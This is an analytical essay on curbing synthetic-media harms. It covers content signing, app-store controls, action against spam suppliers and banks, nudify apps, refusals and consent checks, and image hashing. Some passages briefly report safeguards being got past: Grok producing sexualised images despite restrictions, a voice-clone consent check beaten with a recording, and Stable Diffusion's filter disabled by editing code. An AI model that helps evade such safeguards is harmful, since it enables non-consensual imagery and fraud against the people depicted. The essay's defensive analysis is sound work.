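Signing changed behaviour in software and email because a few companies could put anyone who didn't sign at a disadvantage. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020) notes that Windows and macOS can check signatures when a program first runs, but Linux does not because no single company controls it.

| Item | Who signs | Who checks | What happens without a signature |
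|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Publisher | Windows or macOS | A warning, or refusal for Windows drivers |
| Bulk email | Owner of the domain | Mail provider | Spam folder or refusal |
| Photograph | Camera or editing program | Some platforms and websites | Usually nothing |

A few large platforms also control most of the audience for photographs, so they could in principle impose a similar rule. The difficulty is that hardly any genuine photographs are signed. Suppose that 1% of uploads are fake, that no fake has a valid camera signature, and that a share *s* of genuine photographs has one. The chance that an unsigned upload is fake is then

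0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − *s*)).

| Genuine photographs with a signature | Chance that an unsigned one is fake |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 50% |

If 5% of genuine photographs are signed, the platform can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. Even if 95% were signed, five out of six unsigned uploads would be genuine. A platform that hid unsigned uploads would hide old family pictures and photographs from cheap phones along with the fakes. Microsoft could warn about unknown programs because, by its own figures, at least a quarter of them were malicious.

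The Gmail rule also applied to a group much more likely to comply. Bulk senders are mostly organisations with technical staff, and they need Gmail to deliver their mail. Billions of people take photographs, and few have heard of C2PA. Phone makers could still sign every picture by default, as Apple and Google control the software on nearly all phones. The share of signed pictures would then rise as people replaced their phones, provided messaging apps and platforms stopped stripping the records. Pictures taken before the change would still have no signature.

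Refusing unsigned pictures is more practical where one organisation can tell people how to take them. A news agency can give its photographers cameras that sign their pictures. An insurer can ask customers to photograph a damaged car in its own app, which signs the picture at once. A dishonest customer could still use the app to photograph a fake picture on a screen, so the insurer would need other checks for large claims.

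Marks from generators can't fill the gap, because a picture without one may still be fake.

### Privacy and exclusion

A signature that proves where a picture came from could expose the person who took it. Someone who films police violence may be in danger if the record contains their name, location or a certificate that leads back to their phone. Microsoft has proposed signing under a pseudonym or anonymously, so that a viewer can verify that a trusted device made the recording without learning whose device it was. It has released a prototype, but people at risk will benefit only if device makers adopt the method.

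Privacy can also conflict with security. The standard lets a device leave the location unsigned so that the owner can delete it later, but this also let Golaszewski and colleagues insert a false one. They suggest adding further signatures to handle such deletions. Checking for revoked certificates can also reveal what someone is looking at, because under the method C2PA allows, the checking tool queries the issuer about one certificate at a time. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather have the tool download the whole list of revoked certificates, which reveals much less.

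Exclusion is harder to solve. If viewers come to expect a signature, they may dismiss genuine footage from people with old phones or no internet connection, and a government accused of abuses could encourage them to do so. Platforms can reduce this risk by showing a positive label only on signed items, which is close to what Young and colleagues recommend. But Young and colleagues acknowledge that viewers may still grow suspicious of unsigned items as signatures become common. People filming in a war zone would then need a human investigator to verify their footage, and they can seldom afford one.

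### Who pays, and what is left for detectors

The source pays most of the cost of proving origin. Software publishers buy certificates. Email senders can publish their DNS records for almost nothing, but need staff to keep them correct. Camera makers pay for secure chips and certificates and can pass the cost on to buyers, while generator companies pay for watermarks and the tools that read them. Checking costs less because verifying a signature takes a computer a fraction of a second and doesn't require retraining a detector whenever a new generator appears.

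Sources keep paying for signatures if signing benefits them. A software publisher avoids a warning that would put off customers, and a shop gets its newsletter into the inbox. A photographer who buys a camera that signs its pictures benefits much less, because most platforms strip the record of origin and treat the picture like any other. Some news agencies may pay anyway to protect their reputations. Most other people will probably sign their pictures only if the feature comes free with a phone.

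If marking spreads, it will change the economics of detection. In the earlier example, a platform checked a million uploads, 10,000 of them fake, with a detector that caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine uploads. Suppose the platform now labels 61% of the fakes from their marks and runs the detector only on the remaining 993,900 uploads.

| | Detector alone | Detector after labelling by marks |
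|---|---|---|
| Fakes left to find | 10,000 | 3,900 |
| Fakes the detector catches | 9,000 | 3,510 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 26% |
| Detector's benefit to society before upkeep | $165,100 | about $55,000 |

Society is better off overall, because marks identify most of the fakes cheaply. But the detector now has fewer fakes to find among the same 990,000 genuine uploads, so each one costs more to catch. The detector's upkeep also costs as much as before. The table is based on $20 of harm per fake. Unmarked fakes probably do more, since people who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid marks. If they do $50 of harm each, the detector's benefit is about $161,000, nearly as much as before.

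## Platform controls and action against suppliers

Signatures and watermarks still require somebody to check each item. A phone maker can avoid much of this checking by controlling which programs people can install, and a bank or court can cut off a business that makes fakes for money.

### Closed platforms

Anyone can write a program for a traditional PC, and once installed, the program can usually read most of the owner's files. Phones restrict both. To reach iPhone users, a developer has to register with Apple and submit each app for review. Each app runs in a sandbox, a closed area with its own files, and must ask the user's permission before it uses the camera or contacts. A malicious app that gets through review can therefore do less damage than it could on a PC.

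Android phones have similar permissions but also let owners install apps from outside Google's store. In its security review for 2018, Google reported harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only its store and on 0.68% of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. Google was assessing its own store, and people who install apps from elsewhere may take more risks in general.

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) used data from 12 million Android devices and found a smaller gap. Google's store supplied 87% of all installations and 67% of the unwanted ones, while other app stores supplied 5.7% and about 10%. An app from another store was more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Google's. Google's store still supplied most of the unwanted apps because it supplied most apps overall.

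App stores pay for app review out of their own income, including commissions of up to 30% on sales inside apps. But review also lets one company decide what users may install. In 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, an app that protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. Security can also strengthen companies that are already large. Anderson and colleagues expected Google and Microsoft to gain from spam in the long term, because it drove people to webmail with good filters.

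### The Rustock takedown

The operator of a botnet sends orders to the infected computers through command servers, often rented from ordinary hosting companies. In March 2011 Microsoft used a court order to seize the command servers of Rustock, one of the largest spam botnets. Spam fell by a third within two days, according to Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011). Spam averaged 33 billion messages a day after the takedown, down from 52 billion the week before. IT Pro's *The impact of the Rustock takedown* reported that IBM measured a fall of 35% to 40%.

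The drop of 19 billion messages a day was larger than the 13.8 billion that Symantec attributed to Rustock at its busiest that month. Either the estimates are rough or other botnets also sent less that week. By the end of March, the Bagle botnet was sending the most spam, about 8.3 billion messages a day. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* later reported that Rustock was still inactive and had lost more than half of its infected computers.

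The takedown therefore removed one supplier, but spammers could still hire others. The same had happened in November 2008, when McColo, a hosting company that several botnets relied on, lost its internet connection. Spam fell even more that time, but by Google's count it returned to its old level within about four months.

### The banks behind spam

Spammers who advertise goods need customers to pay, usually by card. The shop's bank, called the acquiring bank, collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa. To find out which banks did this for spammers, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam for *Click Trajectories* (2011), traced them to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and tried to buy 120 products. The customer's bank authorised 76 of the purchases, and 56 payments went through.

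The payment records showed which banks the shops used. Only 13 banks handled the 76 test purchases, and three of them processed payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. That percentage assumes that all websites in a sales programme used the same bank, which the test purchases almost always confirmed. Spammers could replace their other suppliers more easily.

| Supplier | Concentration | Replacing it |
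|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | One registered almost 40% of the domains | A new domain for under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web host | One hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of alternatives, some for $30 a month |
| Acquiring bank | Three served over 95% of the goods | Days or weeks, with set-up fees and background checks |

Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programmes still used the same banks. Most of those that switched moved to banks already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

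A seller also loses money when a bank closes its account. Banks often hold back about 10% of a risky seller's revenue for up to 180 days to cover refunds. A pharmacy that sells $1 million of pills a month would have about $600,000 held by its bank, and could lose all of it.

### What sellers did when they lost their accounts

Soon after the study, brand owners began to use this weakness. They bought a counterfeit product, identified the seller's account and complained to the card network, which could fine the acquiring bank for not acting. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years and 429 successful purchases. Nearly every account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened at the next purchase after an account went out of use.

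| Next purchase from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but the share that stopped taking cards was only slightly higher than without a complaint. The effect was larger for pirated software, where 6 of 16 accounts had no working successor. One software company had pursued every programme and each new account the programmes opened. In late 2011 a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the programmes selling pirated software had closed. Stefan Savage, who worked on both studies, told Krebs on Security that a couple of programmes survived by dropping that company's products, so it had no grounds to complain.

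Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies found more ways around them. Some telephoned new customers or demanded a copy of their identity card, to keep out investigators making test purchases. This also put off real buyers, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others sold generic drugs in place of brands, or told the bank that they sold cosmetics or groceries. The share of pharmacy payments carrying a false category rose from about 10% when the study began to close to 70% in its last two months.

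Evidence on how long such pressure works comes from a related trade, services that flood a victim's website with traffic for a fee. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes how researchers reported the PayPal accounts of 23 services. The share that could take PayPal fell from 70–80% to 10–30%, seven services closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin. Leaked records of one large service, vDOS, cover a longer period. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy found in *Booted* that it earned over $597,000 in two years. Its revenue peaked at over $42,000 a month just before PayPal acted and fell to just over $20,000 by the last full month on record, according to PYMNTS. Losing PayPal may have halved the business, but vDOS stayed online until September 2016, when Israeli police arrested its alleged owners.

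Action against suppliers quickly loses its effect unless it continues. Slides from ICIR, a research centre in Berkeley, describe an action against sellers of fake Twitter accounts. Right afterwards, 90% of the accounts that researchers bought were suspended on arrival, compared with 50% two weeks later.

Brand owners had reason to continue because counterfeits were taking their sales, and they could afford to because each test purchase cost tens of dollars. The International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC) runs a shared complaint system for them. IACC's *RogueBlock* reports over 5,000 closed accounts since 2012 but gives no figure for the effect on sales.

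### Nudify apps and websites

"Nudify" services turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Many are businesses with suppliers similar to those spammers use. Mantzarlis (2025) estimated in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* that the trade might be worth up to $36 million a year. Of the 85 websites investigated, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to deliver their pages, and 54 let customers sign in with a Google account.

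Apple and Google ban "nudify" apps, but Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) counted 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's in January 2026. Google then removed 31 and Apple removed 28, according to AppleWorld.Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). The watchdog searched both stores again in April. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reported that about 40% of the apps in the search results could show women naked or barely dressed, and that the stores' own advertisements and search suggestions sometimes led users to them. Apple removed another 15 apps and Google another seven. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026).

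These figures count apps, so they don't measure whether people made fewer fake nudes. However, they show that the stores had repeatedly approved apps that a small non-profit could find with seven search terms. The stores may have done so partly for the money. Business Today (2026) reported that the apps found in January had earned about $117 million. At a 30% commission, the stores' share would be about $35 million, although both figures include revenue from harmless uses. An app's size can also protect it. Apple threatened to remove Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, over sexual deepfakes but did not.

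Advertising may be a better place to intervene. In June 2025 Meta sued the maker of CrushAI, a group of nudify apps whose advertisements had repeatedly got past Meta's review. Mantzarlis had reported in January 2025 that about 90% of visits to one CrushAI site came from Facebook and Instagram. Keeping the advertisements off Meta's platforms would badly hurt a business that depends on them so heavily, but Meta published no figures on the effect.

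Lawsuits have closed some websites. In 2024 San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of them were offline or blocked in California. The city did not report how many of their visitors switched to other sites. Prosecutors have also acted against sites that publish deepfakes. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) describes the seizure of 12 domains with fakes of more than 1,200 people. The prosecutor would not say whether anyone would be charged, and operators who remain free can register new domains for a few dollars.

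In May 2025, Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, but lost its card processor anyway. In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded copies. A pharmacy that loses its bank has to find another way to collect money, but these users didn't need one because they were giving the models away.

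Laws against suppliers can also be too broad. Masnick and Moody (2026), who write for Techdirt, criticise a Minnesota law against nudification that xAI has challenged in court. The law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even if the person in the picture has agreed. A company that runs an image generator may respond to such a law by refusing lawful requests as a precaution.

### Refusals and consent checks

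The maker of an image generator can block fakes by checking written requests, training the model not to produce certain images, and scanning each finished image before showing it to the user. A change that strengthens or weakens these controls affects every user of the service. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, when people on the social network X could use it to digitally undress others in photographs.

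X then announced restrictions, and Reuters reporters tested them with photographs of themselves and colleagues. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a later one, while competing chatbots refused the same requests. This suggests that companies can make their chatbots refuse such requests if they want to.

A voice-cloning service can seek proof of the speaker's consent by having the customer read a displayed sentence aloud and using software to compare that voice with the sample to be cloned. A scammer who has only a clip from the victim's social media can't easily produce the new sentence. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services and found that four required little more than a ticked box. Its testers got past the check at one of the other two by playing a recording. Proper checks cost little, but each one drives away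 some honest customers, so a service has little reason to introduce them before its competitors do.

None of this binds someone who runs an open model at home. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, came with a filter for sexual images that users could switch off by changing a line or two of code.

### Matching known images and faces

StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, helps adults keep real or AI-generated intimate images of themselves off large platforms.

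1. The person selects the image on their own phone or computer. Software there shrinks it, ignores the colours and reduces its pattern of light and dark to a hash of 256 bits, each 0 or 1.
2. The hash goes to StopNCII, which stores it. The image never leaves the device.
3. Participating companies download the hashes and compute the same kind of hash for pictures on their services.
4. A company counts the bits in which two hashes differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256. With a typical setting, 31 or fewer count as a match.
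5. The company checks the match against its rules and removes the picture if it breaks them.

The tolerance of 31 bits lets the system recognise a picture after someone has compressed or resized it, but a heavy crop or a large overlay can change too many bits. For videos, StopNCII uses an exact hash, so saving the video again in another format prevents a match. Like antivirus signatures, the hashes miss anything new, including a second fake of the same person.

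Hash matching still has two advantages over antivirus signatures. The person shown supplies the sample and knows what it is, so nobody has to find examples or pay experts to label them. Blocking copies of a particular image also helps the victim even if the abuser can make others, whereas malware authors don't care which version of their program gets through. Microsoft acted on 268,899 images in Bing's search results in its first months of using StopNCII's hashes, up to August 2024.

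In October 2025, YouTube began offering creators likeness detection, which looks for a person's face rather than a particular file. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube turns the face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares it with faces in newly uploaded videos. The creator sees the matches and can ask for removal, and YouTube decides each request under its privacy rules.

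| | Antivirus signature | StopNCII hash | YouTube likeness detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored | A pattern from known malware | A summary of a known image | A template of a creator's face |
| What it is compared with | Files on a computer | Images on participating services | Faces in new YouTube videos |
| What it misses | New or altered malware | New images, heavy edits, other services | People who have not enrolled and, at launch, cloned voices |

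Likeness detection can find a fake that nobody has seen before, but it also finds genuine clips of the creator, because it compares faces without judging whether a video is synthetic. The creator makes that judgment, unpaid, and can do it well because people generally know what they have and haven't said on camera. To use the tool, creators also have to give Google a record of their face.

Neither system reaches closed chats. Raza notes that in the South Korean school cases of 2024, the images spread mainly through encrypted messaging. The sender's phone could check a picture's hash against a list before encrypting it, or the recipient's phone could do so after opening it, but many people would object to a phone checking their private messages.

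### Which harms have a supplier

Spammers were good targets for platform controls and action against suppliers because they had to reach millions of people and collect card payments from some of them. People who make synthetic media don't always need a mass audience or card payments.

| Harm | Who can be cut off | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake from a paid app or site | The app's maker, through stores, advertising and card payments | Open models on private computers |
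| Cloned voice in a scam call | The cloning service and the account that receives the money | Open voice models and new accounts |
| Fake celebrity in an investment advertisement | The advertiser, through the platform that sells the space | New advertisers under false names |
| Fabricated political recording | Sometimes the account that posts it | Copies that others share for free |

Action against nudify apps can prevent many sexual deepfakes even though open models exist. A teenager who might use a ten-second app to humiliate a classmate may not spend an evening installing a model. Similarly, many people who bought from pirate pharmacies or hired website attackers gave up once paying became inconvenient.

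The nudify trade has no opponent with the software company's motive. That company lost sales to every pirate shop, so it kept making test purchases until the shops closed. The people shown in fake nudes have no sales to protect and no laboratory to make test purchases. A watchdog, some journalists and a few public prosecutors have done the work instead, and the app stores removed apps mostly after one of them complained. Searching two app stores every month would cost far less than maintaining a detector, but somebody has to pay for the searches as long as the apps keep coming back.

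Targeting bank accounts is the most durable way to act against scam calls, because a criminal can switch to an open voice model at no cost but still needs somewhere to receive the money. British banks now have to refund part of the scam payments their customers' accounts receive.

Political fakes offer no such target. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fabricated recording appeared in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The media were then observing a legally required silence before the election. The recording's maker needed no customers, and closing the account that first posted it would not have removed the copies, so someone still had to establish that it was fake.
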